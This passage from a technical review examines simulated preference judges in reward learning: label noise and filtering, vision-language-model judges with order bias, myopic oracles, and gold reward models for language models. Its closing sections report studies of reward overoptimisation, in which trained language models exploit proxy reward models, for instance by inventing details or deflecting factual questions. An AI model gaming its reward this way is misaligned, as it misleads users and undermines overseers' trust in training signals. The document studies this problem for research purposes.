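PEBBLE earned 280 on HalfCheetah under 40% distance-hybrid noise, slightly more than its 234 under uniform flips. Unlearnable labels alone therefore cannot explain RIME's collapse in the same setting. However, PEBBLE and RIME did not receive identical labels, because the hybrid noise depends on each learner's reward model.

A weakness in RIME's filter probably contributed. If the reward model scores two segments about equally, either label has a divergence of about 0.69 from its prediction. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with 30% uniform flips, RIME's thresholds for Walker and Button Press settled above that value, so reversed labels on such pairs could pass the filter. After the reward model learns from them, the filter may begin to reject correct labels on similar pairs.

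Li and colleagues also tested SURF, which trains partly on its own predicted labels, and RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where its reward models disagree. Neither tries to detect wrong labels. In the paper's text, they write that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of settings on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in their tables give lower figures of 81% (26 of 32), 50% (16 of 32) and 28% (9 of 32).

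Even these figures make RIME look worse than it was, because if four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first about 75% of the time. In a direct comparison of average returns, PEBBLE beat RIME in 34 of 96 settings, and 19 of those 34 were on HalfCheetah. Filtering helped more often than it hurt, but a filter designed for uniform flips can fail badly on other errors.

### Vision-language models as judges

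Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, naturally make errors that depend on the pair being compared. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) used Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V to compare images of an agent's progress on seven tasks. The models were generally more accurate when the difference in progress was larger, most clearly for balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer and pushing a football into a goal. Despite the errors, agents trained on these labels matched or beat agents trained on perfect labels in six of the seven tasks.

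Li and colleagues used three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-VL to judge two of these tasks and compared each with uniform flips at the same error rate.

| Task and judge | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
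| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The smallest model mislabelled nearly half the CartPole pairs, yet the agent still learned to balance the pole. When labels were instead flipped uniformly at random at the same rate, the agent failed completely. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model making most of its errors on pairs of similar images.

If a judge guesses on look-alike pairs and is always right on the others, an overall error rate of 45.8% means that it guesses on 91.6% of pairs and is always right on the remaining 8.4%. If the learner can recognise the clear pairs, the labels carry up to 0.084 bits of information each on average. Independent flips at the same rate leave only about 0.005 bits per label, less than a sixteenth as much.

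The other rows support weaker conclusions. The two larger models had only one run each, and on CartPole both did worse than uniform flips at the same error rate. The agent did not learn to solve the football task with any judge. Some errors on that task came from missed details rather than from similarity within the pair. In one image the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view.

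A model's preference can also depend on the order in which it sees the pair. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested Ovis2, a 16-billion-parameter model, on every ordered pair from 100 images for each of four robot-arm tasks. Although each pair appeared in both orders, Ovis2 preferred the second image 81% to 94% of the time, and its accuracy was between 48% and 59%. Another model, Qwen3-VL, had a much weaker order bias on kitchen tasks and was 60% to 75% accurate.

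Randomising the order of each pair makes a bias towards the second option less harmful. Suppose a judge picks the second clip regardless of its content in 80% of comparisons and answers correctly in the rest. With random ordering, the judge is wrong 40% of the time on every pair, like an oracle that flips 40% of its labels at random. If the software always showed the newer clip second, the reward model would learn to prefer newer clips. The noise function of Li and colleagues cannot represent an order bias, because its error probability is the same in either order.

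### Why errors on close pairs can help or harm

A Boltzmann oracle also makes most of its errors on close pairs, but those errors help the learner measure the gap between the segments. Margin noise is concentrated on pairs that the reward model scores similarly, and it can ruin training. The difference depends on N, the probability that the oracle is wrong on a given pair. The fitted gap for a single pair is ln((1 − N) / N), which is positive when N is below one half, zero at one half and negative above it. A Boltzmann oracle's N approaches one half as the gap closes but never exceeds it, so its answers always favour the better segment on average. The oracle of Mu and colleagues has an N of one half on the pairs where it guesses, so on average its guesses have the same effect as labelling those pairs as ties. If an oracle always reverses close pairs, its N on those pairs is 1 and the fitted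 gap grows without limit in the wrong direction.

Small mistakes can then combine into a large one. Suppose segments A, B and C have true returns of 1.6, 0.8 and 0, and a judge reverses every pair with a gap below 1. The judge wrongly prefers B to A and C to B, but correctly prefers A to C. No ranking agrees with all three answers, so the result depends on how often the learner asks about each pair. The table gives the fitted gap between A and B, which by symmetry equals the fitted gap between B and C.

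| Judge | All three pairs equally often | Each close pair twice as often as A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Guesses on close pairs | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Reverses close pairs | 0 | −0.53 |

If the learner asks about each pair equally often, the reversing judge's answers cancel and the reward model learns nothing about the order. If it asks about close pairs more often, as disagreement sampling tends to do, the model ranks the worst segment first. The model then also gets the order of A and C wrong, even though the judge always compared those two correctly.

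Errors therefore do harm when the judge consistently reverses the correct preference, while closeness alone is harmless. Real judges probably fall between these cases. A judge who sees no difference between two clips has to guess, but one who overlooks the ball may reliably prefer the clip with the more graceful robot.

### Why more labels do not always help

Suppose one judge has an independent 30% chance of error on each answer, and another always gets the same 30% of pairs wrong. If the learner asks about each pair 25 times and takes the majority answer, the first judge's error rate falls to about 1.7%, while the second's stays at 30% however many times the learner asks.

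Asking about new pairs instead of repeating old ones doesn't necessarily correct for a judge's errors. The reward model can average out random errors across similar pairs, but if the judge always overlooks the same detail, similar pairs share the resulting error, and adding more of them makes the reward model more confident in it.

Additional judges help only as far as their mistakes differ. If the errors of n equally accurate judges have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging their answers reduces the random variation as much as averaging this many independent judges:

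n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.2, 25 judges are only as informative as about 4.3 independent ones, and however many judges are added, they never match more than five. Correlated errors may be a particular problem with AI judges. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones.

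The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) draws a similar distinction in its work on debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue and people judge. According to its paper *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a procedure can overcome random human error by sampling enough answers, but it has to ask different questions to avoid systematic error. The paper also warns that a judge who is rarely wrong on ordinary questions may be wrong much more often on the questions that trained debaters produce. The same problem arises in preference learning when software selects the pairs, because an error rate measured on random pairs can understate the rate on the selected ones.

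Mu and colleagues try to select pairs that are easier to compare. Their agent first learns a range of distinct skills, and their method then favours pairs from skills with different estimated returns, while also considering the reward models' uncertainty. This raised the share of pairs that their oracle could distinguish from 24% to 46% on Walker and from 33% to 48% on Cheetah, but only from 36% to 38% on Quadruped walking. People also found the selected pairs easier to judge. The full method learned faster even from a perfect oracle, so avoiding errors cannot explain all of its advantage.

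Li and colleagues tried removing or down-weighting the suspect pairs instead. On Walker with similarity noise, RIME consistently did better when the researchers trained it only on the least similar pairs and set the share to match the true noise rate. Keeping the least similar half also helped at noise rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions require the researcher to know what kind of pair the judge gets wrong. Discarding similar pairs would not help with a judge who misses the ball in clips that otherwise look very different.

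## What does a myopic oracle do to the learned reward?

A myopic oracle makes no random errors. It answers from the ground-truth reward, like a perfect oracle, but it gives some timesteps of a segment more weight than others. Researchers use the word for two opposite designs. An early-weighted oracle discounts rewards late in the segment, and a late-weighted oracle discounts rewards early in it:

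early-weighted score = Σ γ^t · r(t), with t running from 0 to H − 1

late-weighted score = Σ γ^(H−t) · r(t), with t running from 1 to H

Whether an oracle gives more weight to early or late steps, it prefers the segment with the higher score. Ghosal and colleagues used early weighting to simulate myopic judges, and the synthetic judge in the imitation library can use it too. B-Pref's Myopic teacher uses late weighting, with γ = 0.9. Lee and colleagues meant it to represent a judge who remembers the end of a clip and focuses on it.

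At γ = 0.9, a step's weight halves about every 6.6 steps back from the end of the segment. The table shows the share of the total weight on the last ten steps for the two segment lengths in B-Pref.

| Segment length | Perfect oracle | Late-weighted oracle | Early-weighted oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 20% | 65% | 1% |
| 25 steps | 40% | 70% | 14% |

The two designs make opposite mistakes. For example, with three-step segments and γ = ½, the early-weighted oracle weights the steps 1, ½, ¼, and the late-weighted oracle weights them ¼, ½, 1.

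| Rewards in the two segments | True returns | Early-weighted scores | Late-weighted scores | Which oracle errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 4) and (3, 0, 0) | 4 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 4 and 0.75 | early-weighted |
| (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3) | 4 and 3 | 4 and 0.75 | 1 and 3 | late-weighted |

A myopic oracle can make large mistakes. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 per step while walking and nothing while lying down. In one 50-step clip, it walks for 40 steps and then lies down for ten. In another, it lies down for 40 steps and then walks for ten. The first clip has four times the return, but B-Pref's late-weighted oracle scores it at 3.4 and the second at 6.5. If the reward model distinguishes only walking from lying down, it can fit this preference only by rating lying down higher. Comparisons between a clip of steady walking and a clip of steady lying would push it toward rating walking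 higher.

The error rate depends on how rewards vary within a clip. If the reward is constant within each clip, a myopic oracle is always right. If rewards at different steps are independent and normally distributed, B-Pref's oracle would be wrong on about 29% of random pairs of 50-step clips and 20% of pairs of 25-step clips. The early-weighted oracle with the same γ would have the same error rates. Real tasks lie between these extremes, since a robot that is walking now will probably still be walking a moment later.

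### When the bias enters the reward

A reward model usually takes a state and an action as input, but not their position in the clip. Whether myopia distorts the learned reward therefore depends on whether particular states tend to occur at particular positions. The experiments on myopic oracles do not test this directly, so the argument below is based on the formulas.

If the software cuts clips from random points in long episodes, and states follow one another in no particular order, each state is equally likely to appear anywhere in a clip. The oracle sometimes gives a state too much weight and sometimes too little, but on average every state receives the same weight. The learned reward then has a smaller scale than the true reward but the right proportions. In this case, timing acts like random noise and changes the oracle's answer mostly when the two clips have similar returns.

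Whole episodes are different because, if they all start from the same place, the same states always come early. Suppose the three-step segments in the table are complete episodes, in which one state always comes first and earns 3, and another always comes last and earns 4. The early-weighted oracle's answers fit a reward of 3 for the first state and 1 for the last. A learner that adds up rewards can reproduce every answer with these values, so its training loss can be low even though the trained agent will choose the state that earns 3 over the one that earns 4.

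Cutting clips at random does not remove the problem completely. The imitation library's documentation warns that states near the start and end of an episode appear in fewer random clips, because each clip has to fit inside one episode. These states also appear at fewer positions within a clip. An episode's first state can only come first, and its last state can only come last. With 50-step clips, this affects 98 steps of an episode, which is about a tenth of a 1,000-step episode but nearly all of a 100-step one.

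A fixed order of events causes another distortion, even in the middle of a long episode. Suppose a robot always grasps a handle one step before it opens a drawer. Opening the drawer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Random three-step clips can catch these two events in four ways:

| Clip | True return | Late-weighted score | Early-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| other, other, grasp | 0 | 0 | 0 |
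| other, grasp, open | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| grasp, open, other | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| open, other, other | 1 | ¼ | 1 |

A perfect oracle would rate the last three clips equally. The late-weighted oracle prefers the two that include the grasp, which pushes the reward model toward a positive reward for the grasp. The early-weighted oracle prefers the clip without the grasp, which pushes the grasp's reward below zero. A least-squares fit to the scores, with uneventful steps fixed at 0, gives rewards of 0.2 for the grasp and 0.45 for the opening under late weighting, and −0.25 and 0.75 under early weighting.

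Late weighting therefore credits the steps that lead up to a reward. This could speed up learning by giving the agent a signal sooner, but it could also lead the agent to grasp the handle repeatedly without opening anything. Under early weighting, the whole sequence is still worth 0.5, but the behaviour is harder to discover because the loss comes before the gain.

### Correcting for a known discount

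A learner that knows the weights can put them into its own model of the judge. In place of the plain difference in returns, it uses the difference in weighted returns:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Σ w(t) · [r_B(t) − r_A(t)]))

where w(t) is γ^t or γ^(H−t). The fitted r is then an estimate of the reward itself, and the agent can train on it without the judge's weights. In the whole-episode example, the learner would see that a score of 1 at a weight of ¼ means a reward of 4.

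The imitation library lets the learner account for an early-weighted oracle's discounting. Its synthetic judge and its learner have separate discount settings, both 1 by default, which means no discounting. Setting only the judge's discount to 0.9 tests a learner that wrongly assumes no discounting, while setting both to 0.9 tests one that assumes the correct discount. B-Pref's Myopic results show only what happens when the learner doesn't correct for the oracle's myopia.

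Giving the learner the correct weights does not restore the information that the oracle ignored. The number of answers needed to measure a state's reward grows with the inverse square of the state's weight. If a Boltzmann oracle used B-Pref's weights on 50-step clips, the reward of a state that always came first would take about 30,000 times as many answers to measure as that of a state that always came last. A state that appears at many positions avoids this problem, since the learner can rely on the clips in which it has a high weight.

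Shortening the clips also reduces the bias. At γ = 0.9, the lightest step of a five-step clip still has 66% of the weight of the heaviest, and with one-step clips the myopia disappears. But very short clips have drawbacks. Christiano and colleagues found that single-step comparisons made their agents much worse, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* notes that comparisons of single steps summed in this way contain no information about γ, although γ can determine which policy is best.

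*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* treats discounting differently from the oracle studies. A simulated oracle's discount is a mistake by construction, because the experimenter scores the agent on the undiscounted reward. The learner should therefore use γ to interpret the answers but ignore it when training the agent. A person's discount, however, may be part of what the person wants. Someone may truly prefer a robot that delivers one parcel now to a robot that delivers two next week. In that case, the paper suggests, learning would probably benefit from using the person's own discount both to interpret the answers and to train the agent. If the learner assumes a different discount, it will still find a reward that explains the answers, but it may not be able to recover the policies the person would consider best from that reward. The answers alone do not show whether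 a judge's discount is a mistake or a preference. The paper presents its advice as speculation and notes that the subject lacks a rigorous treatment.

A known discount can even make answers more informative. If a perfect oracle ranks outcomes worth 10, 6 and 0, a learner cannot tell from the ranking whether a sure 6 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0. A perfect oracle also prefers a two-step clip with rewards (0, 10) to one with rewards (6, 0). An early-weighted oracle with γ = ½ scores these clips at 5 and 6 and prefers the (6, 0) clip, so a learner that knows γ can conclude that the middle outcome is worth more than half as much as the best, and is therefore better than the gamble. A learner that does not know γ would conclude that the middle outcome is the best of the three.

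### Late-weighted myopia in benchmark tests

Lee and colleagues show their Myopic results only in charts and do not discuss them in the text. The numbers in the table come from a later paper, *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), which tested PEBBLE with all six B-Pref teachers on the benchmark's four tasks. They are normalised returns, averaged over the whole of training and over ten runs.

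| Task | Labels | Perfect | Late-weighted myopia | Boltzmann errors | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Walker | 250 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Quadruped | 500 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Quadruped | 250 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
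| Button Press | 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Button Press | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Sweep Into | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

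Late-weighted myopia did less harm than flipping a tenth of the labels in 14 of the 15 settings. On the two walking tasks, the myopic oracle produced lower returns than the perfect one at every budget, averaging 0.64 against 0.72. On the two robot-arm tasks, it produced higher returns in six of eight settings, averaging 0.46 against 0.42.

Most of these differences could be due to chance. Only two of the 15 gaps between perfect and myopic labels are more than twice their standard error. Perfect labels were better in one, on Walker with 250 labels, and myopic labels were better in the other, on Sweep Into with 10,000. Still, perfect labels were consistently better on the walking tasks, which is some evidence that myopic labels slightly reduce performance there.

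If the advantage on the robot arm is real, it could arise because late weighting gives credit to the steps before a reward. A clip that ends with the gripper near its target scores well even if the gripper started far away, so the labels favour progress. The advantage could also be due to chance, because Boltzmann errors seemed to help on the same task, Sweep Into, at three of four budgets.

Neither paper reports how often the Myopic labels differed from perfect ones, so the results do not show whether learning tolerates late-weighted myopia or whether the oracle rarely made mistakes. Metcalf and colleagues list myopia as less noisy than every fault except skipped queries, but give no error rates. The random clips and fairly steady rewards of a walking robot should keep mistakes rare. Disagreement sampling, which both papers used, probably makes them more common, because the timing of rewards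 is more likely to decide the label when two clips have similar returns.

Metcalf and colleagues also tested their own method, REED, which trains part of the reward model to predict the next state, using everything the agent has experienced and not only the labelled clips. On Walker with 250 labels, myopia reduced PEBBLE's normalised return from 0.59 to 0.43, but reduced that of one version of REED only from 0.85 to 0.79. The researchers say REED helps most when labels are wrong or few. A follow-up paper, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), includes a chart comparing REED with PEBBLE under perfect, noisy, mistaken and equal labels, but not under the myopic oracle.

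### Early-weighted judges and a fitted β

Ghosal and colleagues asked whether a learner can cope with a judge that gives more weight to early rewards if the learner doesn't know about the discount. They reused the coloured grid and the method of fitting β from their experiments on judges that were only noisy, but this judge made Boltzmann choices (with β = 1) based on discounted returns. One learner assumed β = 1 and no discount, a second also assumed no discount but fitted β, and a third knew the true bias.

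The second learner did substantially better than the first within a limited range of γ. Outside that range, even the learner that knew the bias recovered the reward poorly. The range was narrower for comparisons than for demonstrations, in which the judge walks the path itself.

Judging by the formulas, fitting β helps because discounting shrinks the reward gaps between segments, which makes a Boltzmann judge look less rational. Suppose one path earns 0.1 more per step than another for 50 steps. The gap is 5, and a judge with β = 1 and no discount picks the better path 99.3% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the gap falls to about 1, and the judge picks the better path 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 0.2 and no discount also predicts 73%, so a lower β compensates for the smaller gap. Fitting β also suits the tile task because a colour can appear anywhere along a path, so rewards are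 not closely tied to position.

Fitting β cannot fully correct for a myopic judge, because β scales every reward gap by the same factor. An early-weighted judge with γ = ½ usually prefers the reward sequence (3, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 4). A learner that assigns both outcomes their true rewards predicts the opposite preference at any positive β. Lowering β reduces the weight the learner gives to the judge's answer, but does not account for the judge's neglect of late rewards.

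The failure at very low γ has a different cause. With γ = 0.1, the second step counts for a tenth as much as the first and the third for a hundredth, so the judge effectively compares only the first tiles of the two paths. Five such answers provide little information about four colours, whatever the learner assumes.

To examine the failure with demonstrations, Ghosal and colleagues calculated how far the myopic judge's behaviour was from what a Boltzmann model predicts under each of many candidate rewards. At γ = 0.1, the fit was good, and about equally good, for every candidate. The fitted β also hardly varied between reward functions, so the calibration was sound. The learner still did worse than the one with the true model, so a good fit and a stable β are not enough to show that the learner has found the right reward.

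Fitting β also helped when the researchers gave demonstrations two biases, early-weighted myopia and a tendency to care mostly about the best moment of a path. They measured lost reward on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a random one. The default learner lost 0.37, the learner with a fitted β lost 0.11, and the learner with the true model lost 0.05. With myopic e-stops, where the judge halts a path partway, fitting β made little difference.

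Neither these experiments nor B-Pref's tested a correction with late weighting or with deep reinforcement learning. B-Pref used both, but its learner made no correction, while these experiments tested a correction using early weighting, a small grid and exact calculations. If a late-weighted judge makes Boltzmann choices, its gaps shrink in the same way, so fitting β should help there too. However, B-Pref's Myopic teacher has an infinite β, so it never chooses at random.

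### Short horizons and hyperbolic discounting

An exponential discount is only one way to make a judge short-sighted. Chan and colleagues simulated three, all for people who plan and demonstrate rather than compare clips. All three favour early rewards:

- The first has a lower discount factor than the environment specifies, so distant rewards fade gradually.
- The second plans h steps ahead, values all rewards within that horizon equally, and ignores everything beyond it.
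- The third discounts hyperbolically. Its value falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, with a constant k that sets the strength.

In a small grid world, a short-horizon planner's behaviour could inform or mislead a reward learner, depending on what the learner assumed. A large reward lay beyond a hole in the ice and a smaller one lay nearby. A rational planner always took the detour to the large reward, so its behaviour was the same whether the small reward was worth 1 or nothing. A planner that looked five steps ahead went for the small reward if it was worth anything, so a learner that knew the horizon could tell the two cases apart. A learner that assumed Boltzmann noise would conclude that the far reward was not much better than the near one, when the far reward actually lay beyond the horizon of a planner that looked four steps ahead or fewer.

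In their driving simulation, Chan and colleagues also used a standard algorithm that infers a single best estimate of the reward. They compared the estimate with the true reward using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two match perfectly in proportion. The similarity was 0.999 for a driver that planned three steps ahead and 0.35 for one that planned seven.

Inference was clearly better than under the Boltzmann assumption even when the learner assumed the wrong kind of myopia, with a low discount factor in place of a short horizon or the other way round. This is encouraging for efforts to correct for human myopia, because nobody knows its exact form. The result may not hold if the learner confuses early weighting with late weighting, since those two corrections push the reward in opposite directions.

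People who discount hyperbolically can change their minds as a choice approaches. Suppose a reward t steps away has a weight of 1 / (1 + t). A reward of 2 now is worth 2, while a reward of 3 one step later is worth 1.5, so the smaller reward is preferred. If both rewards are ten steps further away, they are worth about 0.18 and 0.25, so the larger reward is preferred. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because an extra delay multiplies both values by the same factor.

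The hyperbolic planner of Chan and colleagues also lacks the preference reversals that distinguish human discounting, at least for single rewards, though its discounting has the same curved shape. Their formula works backwards one step at a time, so a reward of size R that is n steps away gets the value R / (1 + k·n·R), which equals 1 / (1/R + k·n). Delaying two rewards by the same number of steps adds the same amount to both denominators, so their order stays the same.

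A hyperbolic oracle for clips would be easy to build by replacing the weights γ^t with 1 / (1 + t). On a 50-step clip, the first ten steps would have 65% of the weight, the same as under early weighting with γ = 0.9. But the first step alone would have 22%, compared with 10%, and the last step would have about eight times its exponential weight. A learner that assumed an exponential discount would give the wrong weight to both ends of the clip. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Ghosal and colleagues tested such an oracle on comparisons.

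### Which design is closer to a person?

The evidence for early weighting comes mainly from research on how people value future rewards. Ghosal and colleagues cite a history of economic models of discounting and a study that links myopic decisions to negative emotions. Many people show present bias, a tendency to give immediate rewards extra weight. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* argues for scepticism about building a discount factor below 1 into the learner, because people do not typically discount exponentially. It makes an exception for people trained to discount exponentially, as in some financial work.

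Present bias is a better model of a person who is planning or demonstrating than of one who is comparing clips, because someone watching two finished clips neither receives a reward nor waits for one. The viewer could still give early rewards more weight if they decide before the clip ends, or if they are judging a proposed plan instead of a recording. A related problem arises when language-model judges rate an answer before its consequences are known.

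Late weighting is closer to what a viewer does. People often remember the last items in a sequence better than the middle ones (the recency effect). Under the peak–end rule, they judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. Lee and colleagues appeal to memory in general terms, but give no measurement to support γ = 0.9. That value is quite extreme for a short clip. If 50 steps last one to two seconds, like the clips that Christiano and colleagues showed people, the final 0.2 to 0.4 seconds get 65% of the weight. A judge seems unlikely to forget most of what happened a second earlier, especially if they can replay the clip.

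The peak–end rule also differs from late weighting because it includes the peak. For example, segments with rewards of (6, 0, 2) and (1, 3, 3) have returns of 8 and 7. With weights of ¼, ½ and 1, the late-weighted oracle scores them at 3.5 and 4.75 and wrongly prefers the second. A judge who averages the highest and last rewards scores them at 4 and 3 and prefers the first. Chan and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues simulate people who care mostly about the highest reward along a path, which is the peak half of the rule, but only for demonstrations.

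People may also attend to the end of a clip because it shows what is likely to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that a judge scores a clip by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = sum of rewards in the clip + V(final state)

where V is the future reward that the judge expects from the final state. In chess, for example, a viewer who cares only about winning will still prefer a sequence of moves that ends in a strong position, even though nobody has won yet.

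This changes how to interpret the earlier example of the robot on the floor. The clip that ends with the robot walking has a return of 10, and the clip that ends with it lying down has a return of 40. If the judge expects a walking robot to earn at least 30 more in future than a fallen one, it is reasonable to prefer the walking clip. The late-weighted oracle gives the same answer, but it does so because it forgets early rewards, while the judge is predicting future ones. A learner that used late weights to correct for forgetting would therefore misinterpret the judge's preference.

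Marklund and Van Roy suggest learning r and V together. They prove that, under two assumptions about how a judge's choices relate to long-term goals, the r that explains the choices expresses those goals even if the judge's forecasts are wrong. Their method also works if the judge only adds up the rewards in the clip, since the learner can then set V to zero. But a learner that only adds up rewards can find the wrong reward if the judge is forecasting.

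Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' finding that learned rewards give credit in advance as evidence that people look ahead. This evidence is weak because Christiano and colleagues used advance credit to explain a result obtained with synthetic labels. Their oracle added up rewards within the clip and did not estimate future rewards, so the early credit must have come from how the reward model generalised.

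A simple experiment could separate memory from forecasting. Researchers could show people pairs of clips with the same final state and total reward, where one clip has its reward near the start and the other near the end. A judge who gives more weight to late rewards would prefer the second clip, a judge who gives more weight to early rewards would prefer the first, and a judge who adds up rewards and looks ahead would have no preference. Pairs with identical rewards but different final states would test forecasting. A small set of answers to both kinds of pair would also show which weighting, if either, an oracle should use.

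## How are simulated oracles used to study language models?

Atari games have scores and simulated robots have reward functions, which a program can use to compare two behaviors. A paragraph of advice has no built-in measure of quality, so researchers who want a simulated judge for language models first have to decide where its ground-truth reward will come from.

Software can check a few kinds of text directly, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known result, or by running a database query and inspecting the output. Most requests to a chatbot have no such check. Researchers can also build a difference in quality into the text. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) instructed customer-service agents to perform well, passably or badly on a criterion such as friendliness, and labelled the conversation with the better instruction as the better one. In a sample of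 150 pairs, the majority of three human judges agreed with that label 73% of the time. Removing the pairs on which two language models' preferences contradicted the label raised agreement to 85% on the remaining 104.

Two other designs have had more influence on research into noisy feedback. In one, researchers treat a trained reward model's score for each answer as the truth. In the other, they prompt general-purpose language models to choose between answers as human annotators would.

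### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the first design to measure a problem that was too expensive to study with people. If a language model trains too hard on a learned reward, its answers eventually get worse, because the training exploits the reward model's mistakes. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for its InstructGPT models, and treated its score as the true human preference. This is the gold reward model.
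2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The answer with the higher gold score always won, as with a perfect oracle.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised the language model's answers against a proxy and tracked both scores.

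They optimised using best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how much they had optimised by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n, this divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

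The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence, with the starting score set to zero. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the position and height of its peak.

| Method | Gold score | Position of peak | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
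| Best-of-n | d · (α − β · d) | d = α / 2β | α² / 4β |
| Reinforcement learning | d · (α − β · ln d) | d = exp(α/β − 1) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Neither is the rationality coefficient. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5 (about 1,400 samples). Halving β doubles both the peak score and the value of d at which it occurs.

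The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results well up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More data also helped, but proxies of every size remained close to chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, while repeating the same data four times gave no improvement over a single pass. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

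Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected gold gain = proxy gain · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of every gain in the proxy score is a real gain, and the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues suspect that the fall in the gold score comes mainly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and still reward length well after it stops helping.

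One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole.

### Overoptimisation since 2022

The numbers above describe models of the GPT-3 generation, but the general pattern has held up since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) covers evidence that newer training methods, DPO and its relatives, decline in a similar way, although they train no separate reward model. It also covers evidence that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, with smaller benefits each time. Gao and colleagues' curve also implies these shrinking benefits. If k reward models each cover an equal share of the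 distance, the final gold score rises by β · d · ln k, so going from one model to two helps as much as going from two to four.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, three MIT researchers repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

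√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The reasoning treats training as a choice among many answers whose quality follows a bell curve. The best of M random draws exceeds the average by about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, and a learner cannot expect to gain more than the best answer it has information about. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, so it raises this ceiling by only about 41%. The law fitted their measurements closely (R² of 97% to 99%), with perfect labels and with Boltzmann ones. In the theory, Boltzmann noise changes the constant in front of the guaranteed gain, but not how the gain grows with M and K.

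In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) examined what the exploited answers contain. They trained policies on proxies that were equally accurate on ordinary pairs, then scored the policies with two gold models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Equally accurate proxies can also teach quite different faults. Neither proxy checked facts, but one rewarded confident detail and the other rewarded a show of diligence. Policies trained on the first invented details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests, while those trained on the second deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

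### Why a flawed gold model can still be useful

A gold model is itself a reward model and also makes mistakes. In the riddle example, it scored the pothole answer 0.55, higher than the sponge answer.

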